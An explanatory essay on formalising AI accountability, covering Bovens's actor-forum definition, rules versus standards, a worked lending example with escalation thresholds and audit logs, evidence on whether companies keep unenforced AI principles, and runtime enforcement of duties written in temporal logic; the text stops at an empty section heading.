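# Writing AI accountability as formal rules: escalation thresholds, responsibility maps and audit logs

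## What accountability requires and what makes a rule formal

AI accountability is the area of AI governance that deals with who must answer for what an AI system does, and to whom. Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people. Several companies may have contributed to one system, and the clerk who passes on its decision often cannot explain how the system reached it. Much of the early response consisted of principles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives a typical one in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, which states that those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable for the systems' proper functioning, according to their roles, the context and the state of the art.

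Critics doubt that such loose wording can withstand commercial pressure, and some want exact rules instead. These rules would require developers to pass a decision to a person when some measure crosses a set value, name an accountable person for every output, and log every step. Whether they would work depends on what accountability consists of, which political scientists have worked out in some detail, and on what makes a rule exact, an old problem in law.

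### Bovens's definition

Much of the writing on AI now borrows its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. The paper is about the European Union, where people complained that institutions lacked accountability but used the word for so many good things (openness, fairness, efficiency, responsiveness) that nobody could check whether a given agency had it. Bovens compared the term to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the account and judge the conduct. Depending on the judgement, the actor may face consequences.

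The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The forum need not have given the actor its task. For example, a court can call an official to account even if it did not appoint her.

Giving an account usually has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, explains and justifies it. The explanation must go to a particular forum, and the actor must feel bound to give it, so general publicity does not count. The forum can then question the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum may pass judgement, and consequences may follow, ranging from fines and disciplinary measures to a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation.

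Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Some would call a relationship accountable even if it involved only reporting and debate. Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment, though the forum need not impose them. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without the power to punish, and because a forum may also approve or reward. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the definition to AI and holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. He also notes Lindberg's narrower view, which counts only penalties for failing to answer properly as part of accountability. On that view, if a bank answered all its regulator's questions and the regulator then fined it for discrimination, the fine would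 not be part of accountability. Bovens's broader reading is more useful for judging rules about AI, since people who ask for accountability generally want bad conduct itself to have consequences.

However, the definition doesn't say what standards the forum should use to judge. In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) list these standards as a separate feature of accountability, alongside others such as the agent, the forum and the process. Lechterman (2021) concludes in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that accountability serves mainly to check that people comply with norms, and that no theory of accountability can supply those norms. For example, a lender could answer fully to an attentive forum for faithfully carrying out a bad lending policy.

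### Responsibility, liability, transparency and control

The word "accountability" is also used for several related ideas. One is responsibility, which, as the OECD uses the word, can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, with or without moral weight. Responsibility needs no forum, so a programmer whose careless error makes people lose their loans is responsible even if nobody ever asks her about it. Someone can also be accountable for a harm without having been at fault, as under the legal doctrine of strict liability, an example given by Novelli and colleagues.

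Philosophers disagree about whether accountability requires responsibility. Lechterman reports one view on which nobody can be accountable for a state of affairs without being responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, in a 1996 study of computing, held that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, adds some practical reasons for choosing an accountable actor who did not directly cause the harm: the actor's wealth, ability to explain, or place in the hierarchy. Any rule that names one person as accountable for every output of a machine depends on Nissenbaum's view, because that person will often have done nothing in particular to produce the output.

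According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, liability concerns who must compensate for harm under the law, and people often confuse it with responsibility. Liability can also be separate from accountability. For example, a lender can pay to settle a claim out of court without admitting or explaining anything.

A lender could be transparent, publishing its refusal rates and entire credit policy online, and still not have to answer to anyone. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability because it may give forums the information they need, but publication does not by itself bring scrutiny from any particular forum. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) calls transparency alone "publication without consequence". Its review of 122 studies bearing on applications of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, found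 writers still treating accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability.

Control matters most for what follows because exact rules for AI rely heavily on it. Orders, budgets and laws steer conduct in advance. Accountability, in Bovens's account, examines conduct afterwards and is only one form of control. The distinction is less clear in practice, because officials who expect awkward questions change their behaviour before anyone asks. Still, a rule can tightly control a system without requiring anyone to explain anything.

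### Rules, standards and mechanical procedures

Lawyers have argued since at least the nineteenth century about how exact a legal command should be. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, takes from the German jurist Rudolph von Ihering the term "formal realizability" for the degree to which a command has the character of a rule. At the extreme, the command gives an official a list of easily recognised facts and one fixed response when all of them are present. Ihering's prime example was deciding legal capacity by age alone. At the opposite pole stands a standard, such as good faith, due care or reasonableness. A standard refers directly to the purpose behind the law, so a judge has to find the facts and then assess them in the light of that purpose. (The published specifications of bodies such as ISO are a different thing, and the name for them here is technical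 standards.)

Kennedy uses the age of majority to show the drawback of exact rules. Suppose lawmakers want to protect people who are too immature to decide freely, and set the age of majority at 21. The rule will restrict some capable 20-year-olds and fail to protect some immature older people. Judged by its own purpose, it requires officials to treat some people arbitrarily. Lawmakers accept this when they think that letting each official judge each person's maturity would lead to worse arbitrariness. An exact rule also gives the public certainty and restrains officials, who find it harder to act on bias or grant favours when everyone can see what the rule is.

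Rules are also harder to keep exact as they multiply. A single legal age for everything is simple, but Kennedy observes that having different ages for voting, driving, drinking and contracting leads to disputes about which rule governs a borderline case. A lender with one limit for car loans and another for business loans would have to decide which applies to a self-employed plumber's van.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of cost and timing. Rules typically cost more to create because someone must settle their content in advance. Standards tend to cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges what they did. When people can learn at little cost how a rule applies to them, they are also more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they act.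 Rules are therefore most useful where many similar cases recur. A lender, for example, can settle on a figure once and use it in every application at almost no further cost. This partly explains why exact rules appeal to people who govern software.

Software, however, needs stricter rules than Kennedy's official does, because it cannot fall back on good sense. It can carry out what logicians call a mechanical procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a procedure. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces its result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error; a person could in principle work through it with only pencil and paper; and that person needs no insight, intuition or ingenuity. A formal rule, then, is one exact enough for a mechanical procedure to decide from recorded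 facts whether someone followed it.

A formal rule is only as reliable as the recorded facts it uses. To apply the age rule, a program subtracts a date of birth from today's date and compares the result with 21. If the date of birth is false, the program can return the wrong answer, and nothing in the rule reveals the error. Many terms that look factual also have what lawyers call open texture, which means that some cases remain unsettled however carefully the drafter defines the term.

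### A lender with three rules

Suppose that a lender uses an AI system to decide loan applications, under three rules.

- **R1.** A qualified person must decide any refusal with an estimated chance of error above 5%, and any loan above 50,000 euros, before the decision takes effect.
- **R2.** Every output has a named accountable person.
- **R3.** The lender logs every step and keeps the log for six months.

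The two figures in R1 are escalation thresholds, values of some measure above which a decision must go to a person or a higher authority. R2 calls for a responsibility map, a record that assigns each output to one or more accountable people. R3 calls for an audit log, a time-ordered record of what the system and its users did, which others can examine later.

Suppose an applicant asks for 20,000 euros, and the system refuses her and estimates a 4% chance that it is wrong. Neither threshold applies, so the refusal takes effect without human review. If the estimate were 6%, a person would have to decide. In both cases, a named person, such as the head of consumer lending, is responsible for the decision, and the log records the applicant's data, the system's estimate and the result.

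Even these short rules are only partly formal. A program can check the 50,000-euro limit by comparing two numbers. The 5% limit is just as easy to check once the estimate exists, but somebody has to decide what counts as an error and build the model that estimates it. "Qualified" works like a standard until the lender replaces it with a test such as a list of licence holders, and "every step" leaves "step" undefined. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that papers often mention human oversight without specifying which human reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. R1 at least specifies when a person must step in and gives that person authority to decide, but it doesn't specify what evidence the decision should rest on.

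The table compares the rules with the parts of Bovens's definition.

| Part of the definition | R1: escalation | R2: named person | R3: log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Puts a person behind some decisions | Identifies one for every output | May show who did what |
| Forum | None | None | None |
| Duty to explain and justify | None | Someone who could explain, with no duty to | Material for an explanation |
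| Questioning | None | Someone to question, if a forum exists | A way to check the answers, for six months |
| Judgement | The lender's own, on individual cases, in advance | None | Evidence for it |
| Consequences | None | Someone who could face them | None |

R1 is mainly control, because it gives the human reviewer no claim to an explanation from the people who built or chose the system. Her own decision also becomes conduct for which somebody ought to answer. There is still some case for calling her a forum, since she judges the system's proposed decision and can overturn it. Kun allows that a manager can act as a forum for AI developers by reviewing them, and Novelli and colleagues count checks made in advance as a form of oversight.

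R2 comes closest to what many people mean by accountability. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) sums up the problem of accountability as understanding who is responsible for an AI system's decisions, although its fuller definition adds mechanisms for intervening when things go wrong. R2 alone would nearly meet the short version. It is also relevant to what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell whom to call to account. However, Bovens's definition of accountability requires more than naming who is responsible.

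R3's log provides material for the later stages. The OECD recommends traceability so that people can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. But keeping a log does not start an inquiry, and a forum that first asks questions in the eighth month may find that the records no longer exist.

None of the three rules creates a forum, requires anyone to reply to it or sets a consequence for a bad answer. The refused applicant may never learn whose name is in the responsibility map. The rules give her no right to see the log, and they allow the head of consumer lending to ignore her if she writes to him.

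Other law may give her more. Article 18(8) of the European Union's 2023 directive on consumer credit, as reproduced by the legal site Lawplayer, covers creditors who assess creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data. Consumers must have the right to obtain human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). It lets the applicant bring in a person by asking, whereas R1 brings one in when the lender's own figures cross a line.

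The lender could make that duty a fourth rule, requiring a reply to every refused applicant within 30 days. A program could check that a letter went out in time. Checking whether the letter explained anything is harder, and the lender would again have to ask what a mechanical procedure can decide. So we need to find out whether anyone can specify and enforce such rules reliably, and what they leave out even when everybody obeys them.

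## Whether principles without enforcement survive commercial pressure

People who want exact rules for AI usually start from the claim that a company facing no penalty for breaking a promise will break it once keeping it costs enough. This claim needs some qualification, because companies sometimes keep promises that nobody enforces. A little algebra helps show where the claim holds.

### The argument as an inequality

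Suppose that a firm has adopted a principle, and that keeping it costs the firm an amount c. If the firm breaks the principle, a public authority may catch it, with probability p, and impose a penalty F. The firm also loses something in reputation or self-respect, even if no authority acts. Call that loss R. (It is an amount of money, and has nothing to do with the lender's rules R1 to R3.) A firm guided only by cost keeps the principle when

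pF + R ≥ c

The argument against relying on principles then runs as follows.

1. A firm guided by cost keeps a principle only if pF + R is at least c.
2. Without enforcement, pF is zero, so R alone must be at least c.
3. Competition raises c, because rivals who ignore the principle can charge less or release products sooner.
4. R does not rise along with c.
5. So once competition is strong enough, firms drop principles that nobody enforces.

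Suppose the lender has promised on its website that a person will look at every doubtful refusal. The reviews cost 100,000 euros a year. Its managers think that dropping them would cost about 150,000 euros a year in lost customers (R), allowing for the chance that nobody notices, so they keep the promise. Then a rival begins to decide every application within seconds, and the lender, whose reviews take two days, loses 200,000 euros a year in business. Keeping the promise now costs 300,000 euros a year, so the managers drop it. A regulator could change their minds if the expected fine, pF, came to at least 150,000 euros. That would require a fine of 7.5 million euros if the regulator caught 2% of such breaches, or 1.5 million if it caught 10%.

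Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Someone who accepts the first three premises can still expect firms to keep their principles if R is large. A breach damages a firm's reputation only if outsiders learn of it and care, but managers and staff may lose self-respect even if nobody else knows. A vague principle weakens both effects, because managers can tell the public and themselves that they are still keeping it.

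The argument also risks becoming true by definition. If we infer R from what a firm did, we will assign a large R whenever it kept a promise and a small R whenever it broke one, so the inequality will fit any conduct. To learn anything from it, we need to know beforehand what makes R large or small.

### What doctors have and AI developers lack

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) is still one of the fullest answers to this question. Mittelstadt argued that ethical principles work in medicine because of things that AI development lacks. At least 84 initiatives had by then published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that many of the lists resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The resemblance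 looked encouraging because principles have had real influence in medicine.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent to the patient, since companies owe their main duty to shareholders and the people whom a system judges may never deal with its developer. Medicine also has centuries of experience, including its own disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings, and American research rules followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. As a result, doctors can consult a detailed account of good practice, while the codes of the big computing associations remain short and theoretical.

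Hospitals use ethics committees, precedents and institutional policies to apply principles to decisions about patients. AI developers have to work out for themselves how to apply principles like "fairness", which people with different political beliefs reasonably interpret in incompatible ways. A negligent doctor can lose her licence or be sued for malpractice. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, so one expelled by a professional association can keep working.

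Only the licence and the lawsuit count towards pF. The shared aim, history and working methods affect R, because they make a breach easier to recognise and more shameful among colleagues. Mittelstadt thought reputation could also push AI companies towards ethics, but only while the public remembered the issue.

Hospitals and drug companies also face commercial pressure, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. This is a good argument, but it credits the law more than professional culture. It also means that his comparison with AI developers depends on the laws in force when he wrote, in 2019. The European Union has since adopted its AI Act, and developers who sell there now face legal duties that they didn't face then.

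In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines and asked whether they affect the decisions of people in the field. He answered, "No, most often not." Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80% of the guidelines. He noticed that these were also the topics for which engineers had, or could develop, technical fixes.

Hagendorff also argued that companies like ethics partly because nobody can enforce it. By publishing guidelines, a company suggests to legislators that the industry can govern itself and needs no new law. If he is right, publishing a principle can benefit even a firm that never intends to keep it, because publication makes a real F less likely. The motive is hard to prove, and Hagendorff largely infers it from what companies stood to gain. But he is right that publishing a principle and keeping it are separate decisions, and the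 inequality applies only to keeping it.

Hagendorff also recorded a case that complicates his own view. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI project, after its employees protested. He allowed that some of the motives were ethical, but added that the withdrawal also made economic sense because a damaged reputation costs money. In terms of the inequality, the employees raised R above c.

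### Whether codes change what people do

Hagendorff's main experimental evidence came from *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is one of the largest professional bodies in computing. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told roughly half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions developers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure.

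The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. This was also true when the analysis included only students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

Hagendorff overstated this result in reporting that the effectiveness of codes is almost zero. McNamara and colleagues warned that a larger sample might reveal an effect, and that they had measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Some dilemmas also left little room for improvement. When asked whether to take company data home on a personal hard drive, 32 of the 34 students who hadn't seen the code already gave the cautious answer. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what a code adds to a general statement. No participant stood to lose any money,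 so c was zero. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about commercial pressure, though it suggests that reading a code adds little to R.

Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to emit less during official tests than on the road. The study also found that none of them was willing to write similar software, whereas some of the other students were. Knowledge of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, and perhaps conscientious students read more news. But Volkswagen had by then paid about 30 billion dollars, so students who remembered the case had a concrete idea of what a breach can cost.

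Research on codes of ethics in other professions is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list several studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may explain the disagreement. It found that a code alone had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it.

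Better evidence comes from firms with money at stake. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and after several other accidents, the American public turned against the chemical industry. Favourable opinion fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that together contained more than 100 management practices. Every year each member assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nobody outside had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

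In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members. They used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 American facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size and branch of the industry. They scored each firm by how far its plants' emissions were above or below that estimate.

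The firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in their branch, and after joining they improved no faster than non-members. In some of the statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that the programme made members worse. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, which would have made the programme look like a success to anyone who saw only that total.

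King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". If outsiders can't tell which members make an effort, a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation without making one. A shared reputation makes this worse. Polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a polluter bore only part of the damage it did to the industry's name. R may therefore have been small for each firm even if it was large for the industry.

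The study's models explain little of the variation between firms, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly. The study is still important to the case for formal rules because Responsible Care was much more specific than most AI principles. It listed over 100 practices and required yearly reports, though it let each firm set its own targets. These detailed requirements did not make up for the lack of outside checks.

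King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's self-regulation with that of the American nuclear industry, whose operators also set up a body to regulate themselves. That body could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry later moved in the same direction. The Duke Chronicle (2002) reported that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King observes that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and discipline members with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

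### What AI companies did with their promises

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect their models from theft. The most systematic check on AI companies' voluntary commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

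The researchers scored what companies disclosed, so these scores aren't rates of compliance. A company that kept every promise but published nothing would have scored zero. This probably affects security most, because companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports average about 17%.) Other scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no models that generate them and got the points automatically.

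The differences between indicators are more informative and roughly match what the inequality predicts, since companies did most where c was low or even negative. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every danger on the White House's list, and only those two had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. However, no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology, although that sounds fairly cheap to do. Perhaps nobody was watching for it, so R was also close to zero.

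Vague wording also protected the companies by making broken promises hard to prove. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed only 76% of the time, largely because the commitments were ambiguous.

Google's pledge on weapons was much more specific. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces it to the outcry over Project Maven in 2018, when the company let its contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. Google deleted the promise on 4 February 2025. According to the Jersey Evening Post (2025), the new principles refer instead to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". That wording is too vague for anyone to show that a particular weapon plainly violates it.

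Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, reported that a Google spokesperson referred them to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. Google did not give competition for contracts as its reason for the change. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after the company's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration. Commercial pressure is probably part of the explanation, but the published reasons don't establish it. The pledge also deserves some credit for lasting more than six years. A promise that a company keeps makes no news, so a list of newsworthy cases will exaggerate how often principles fail.

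Anthropic was more open about its reasons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework dating from September 2023 for handling catastrophic risks from its models, set levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that commitment. It includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, call it the policy's most significant update yet.

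The company's explanation closely matches the argument against principles. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In that argument's terms, competition had raised c, and the lack of effective regulation had kept pF close to zero.

According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an unsigned commentary, Anthropic would still pause if its own leadership judged that two conditions held at once. The commentary also quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up "less safe". A firm that believes this argument no longer thinks keeping the promise would do any good, so it loses little self-respect by giving the promise up. Competition can therefore lower R as well as raise c, which makes premise 4 stronger than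 it first looked. The argument is convenient for a company under pressure, but it may also be correct. A rule that bound every developer would answer it, because no developer would have to pause alone.

Anthropic's reputation suffered. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. The company went ahead anyway, and by July 2026 it had issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

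Google and Anthropic each changed the text of a promise instead of breaking it. Any firm can do this with principles it wrote itself, though not with a statute. Changing a promise is probably less damaging than breaking it, since the firm can present the change as a considered revision and avoid a charge of hypocrisy. So the R that matters is often the penalty for amending a promise in public, which may be much smaller than the penalty for being caught breaking it.

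### Promises that firms kept

Some firms do carry out what they promise. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities under the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out which of those that had committed to self-regulation went on to improve. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and less likely to when they had a poor record of obeying the law.

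Both halves of the surveillance finding fit the inequality. When regulators watch a firm, p goes up. When they watch its competitors too, those competitors find it harder to undercut the firm by cheating, so c goes down.

Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions, whereas a simple cost calculation would suggest that threats help. One explanation is that a firm that promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, while a firm that volunteers already cares about the result and so has a larger R from the start. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on such motives but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". All of their facilities were subject to a law with penalties, so pF was never zero. Their study therefore supports principles as an addition to enforcement but doesn't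 test whether principles work alone.

### How large R is

R is clearly not always zero. In 2018, when people inside Google could see what the company was doing and the public was paying attention, employees made R large enough to end a military contract. R seems to have been much smaller in Responsible Care, where outsiders couldn't tell one member from another. R also seems to change over time. The 2018 protest gave Google a reason to make its pledge, but didn't prevent the company from deleting it in 2025.

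The evidence therefore supports the claim that unenforced principles fail when c, the cost of keeping them, is large compared with R, what the firm expects to lose by breaking them. R is often small because outsiders can't see whether the firm has kept its word. The clearest support for the importance of c is Anthropic's own explanation of why it gave up its commitment to pause, and none of these cases clearly shows an AI company bearing a very large cost for a principle that nobody could enforce. R matters too, because a firm can neglect a principle that costs little if nobody is looking, as perhaps happened with the promise to inform citizens, and it might keep an expensive one if breaking it would cause an uproar among its staff. Nobody has measured c or R in any of these cases, so this is a judgement about which explanation fits best, and a few well-documented cases of costly restraint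 could change it.

This gives exact rules one advantage even before any law enforces them. If the lender promises to "treat applicants fairly", hardly anyone can show that it hasn't. If it promises that a person will decide every refusal with an estimated chance of error above 5%, a journalist, a former employee or a rival with access to the records could show that it broke the promise, and R would rise. But the lender can still withhold the records or quietly change 5% to 10%.

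## Writing accountability duties in logic that software can enforce

A lender that promises to have a person decide every doubtful refusal can break that promise by accident, because a clerk forgets or is too busy. Software could prevent this by checking each decision against the rule and blocking any that breaks it. Computer scientists call this runtime enforcement, and the program that does it an enforcer. Legal enforcement, by contrast, usually begins after a breach. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) recommend runtime enforcement for the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, because most companies apply that law poorly and fines alone seem unlikely to change this.

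Software can enforce a rule only if it has one exact meaning, so somebody first has to translate the rule from English into logic. The translation helps separate the duties that software can guarantee from those whose violations it can only detect.

### Duties, events and traces

Deontic logic, the logic of duties, expresses obligations, prohibitions and permissions with one symbol, O. O p means that p ought to be the case. A prohibition on p is O not-p, and a permission for p is the absence of that prohibition. R1 can therefore require the lender to make sure that a person decides certain cases before the decisions take effect or, equivalently, forbid it to let those decisions take effect until a person has decided. The prohibition suits software better because a program can block an action much more easily than it can make a person act.

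Temporal logic describes what happens in what order. The lender's system reports events to the enforcer, such as a refusal taking effect, along with details like the application number and the amount. The enforcer stores each event with its time, and the sequence from one run of the system is a trace. A formula is true or false of a trace. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "if", formulas need operators for time:

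- ALWAYS p means that p holds now and at every later point.
- ONCE p means that p holds now or held at some earlier point.
- EVENTUALLY p means that p holds now or will hold at some later point.

An operator can also carry a time limit, as in "EVENTUALLY, within 30 days". With a few invented event names, R1 becomes:

```
ALWAYS FORALL a, d, m, r.
  ( takes_effect(a, d, m, r)
    AND ( m > 50000 OR (d = refusal AND r > 0.05) ) )
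  IMPLIES
  EXISTS p. ONCE ( decides(p, a, d) AND qualified(p) )
```

The formula means that whenever a decision d on an application a takes effect, and either the amount m is above 50,000 euros or d is a refusal with an estimated chance of error r above 5%, some person must have made that decision, at that moment or earlier, and must have been qualified when making it.

The formula has to settle several questions that the English rule left open. It counts the amount that the applicant asked for, so a refused request for 60,000 euros is a "loan above 50,000 euros". Because "qualified" stands inside ONCE, a reviewer whose licence has lapsed since she decided still counts. A decision also satisfies ONCE no matter how long ago it was made. If a reviewer decides on Monday, the applicant corrects her stated income on Tuesday and the refusal takes effect on Wednesday, the lender has complied, even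 though nobody looked at the corrected figure. A stricter version would use the operator SINCE to require that no new data have arrived since the reviewer decided.

R2 is shorter:

```
ALWAYS FORALL a, d.
  output(a, d) IMPLIES EXISTS p. ONCE named(p, a)
```

"At all times, whenever the system issues an output d on application a, the lender has named somebody as accountable for a, either then or earlier." The order matters here too, because if EXISTS p came first, one person would have to be accountable for everything the system ever produced. As written, the lender can name a different person each time, or ten people at once, and the formula doesn't require those people to know they have been named.

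### What a monitor can prevent

The simplest monitor can only stop a program. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. It checks the steps the program has taken and the one it is about to take, and halts the program if that step would break the rule. It therefore has to evaluate each run without comparing it with others. It also can't allow a breach that later steps might correct, because the run might end first. Finally, every breach has to be detectable after a finite number of steps. Rules within these limits are safety properties, which roughly means that they forbid some bad event.

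R1 is a safety property. The bad event is a doubtful refusal taking effect without a qualified person's decision in the trace, and a monitor can stop the refusal at that moment. If the lender instead required a person to review every doubtful refusal eventually, no finite record could prove a breach, because someone could still review the case later. Requiring the review within 24 hours would make that rule a safety property, because a breach would be visible as soon as the 24 hours passed without a review.

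But a monitor may be unable to prevent a breach that everyone can see. Schneider pointed out that halting a program doesn't stop the clock, so a monitor that can only halt programs cannot enforce a deadline in seconds. It could enforce a limit on the number of steps a program takes, because a halted program takes no more steps. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made this precise by separating the actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Their example is a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three ticks. A monitor has to accept a request followed by three ticks, since the delivery might still arrive before the next tick. If it doesn't, the fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

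The same paper has a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure. This rule also involves time, but the monitor can enforce it by blocking logins. A halting monitor can therefore make a lender wait, for example by holding every refusal for 24 hours, but it can't make the lender act.

This is also a weakness of R1. Schneider describes a monitor that, once a seller has taken a customer's money, blocks the seller from doing anything else before serving the customer. The seller can still comply by doing nothing. Similarly, the lender can obey R1 by leaving doubtful applications undecided forever, which for the applicant is much like a refusal.

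### Enforcers that can act

Later enforcers can do more than halt a program. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, present a tool called WhyEnf that can also order the system to do things. They divide events into those that the enforcer can cause, those it can suppress and those it can only observe. One of their examples is the right to have personal data erased:

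```
ALWAYS FORALL c, d, u.
  deletion_request(c, d, u)
  IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0, 30 days] delete(c, d, u)
```

In English, the rule is that whenever user u asks for the deletion of data d in category c, the data must be deleted within 30 days. In the worked example, a request arrives on day 10. The enforcer waits until day 40 and orders the deletion just before the clock moves on. This works only because the duty has a finite deadline (without one, the enforcer could wait forever) and because a program can carry out the deletion. The enforcer must also be fast enough to exchange messages with the system and compute its answer between two ticks of the clock.

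The same paper reproduces a formula for data minimisation, the principle that companies should collect only the data they need. The formula requires a company that collects data to use them eventually, but it sets no deadline. A company that has held unused data for years can therefore always claim that it will use them some day.

Human review, by contrast, can have a deadline, but software can't make it happen. A program can put the case in a reviewer's queue, remind her and alert her manager, but she may still not read it. The lender could replace the duty with one that software can fulfil, such as "within 24 hours, either a person decides or the system sends the case to a senior manager". An enforcer can guarantee that, but only by sending a message. A bolder rule would grant the loan automatically if nobody decided in time, which would at least give the lender a strong reason to employ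 enough reviewers.

Researchers judge an enforcer by whether it is sound and transparent. It is sound if every run it lets through complies with the rule, and transparent if it leaves compliant runs unchanged. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An enforcer that blocked every refusal, reviewed or not, would never let the lender break the part of R1 about refusals, but a bank could not operate with it.

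### Translating an article of the GDPR

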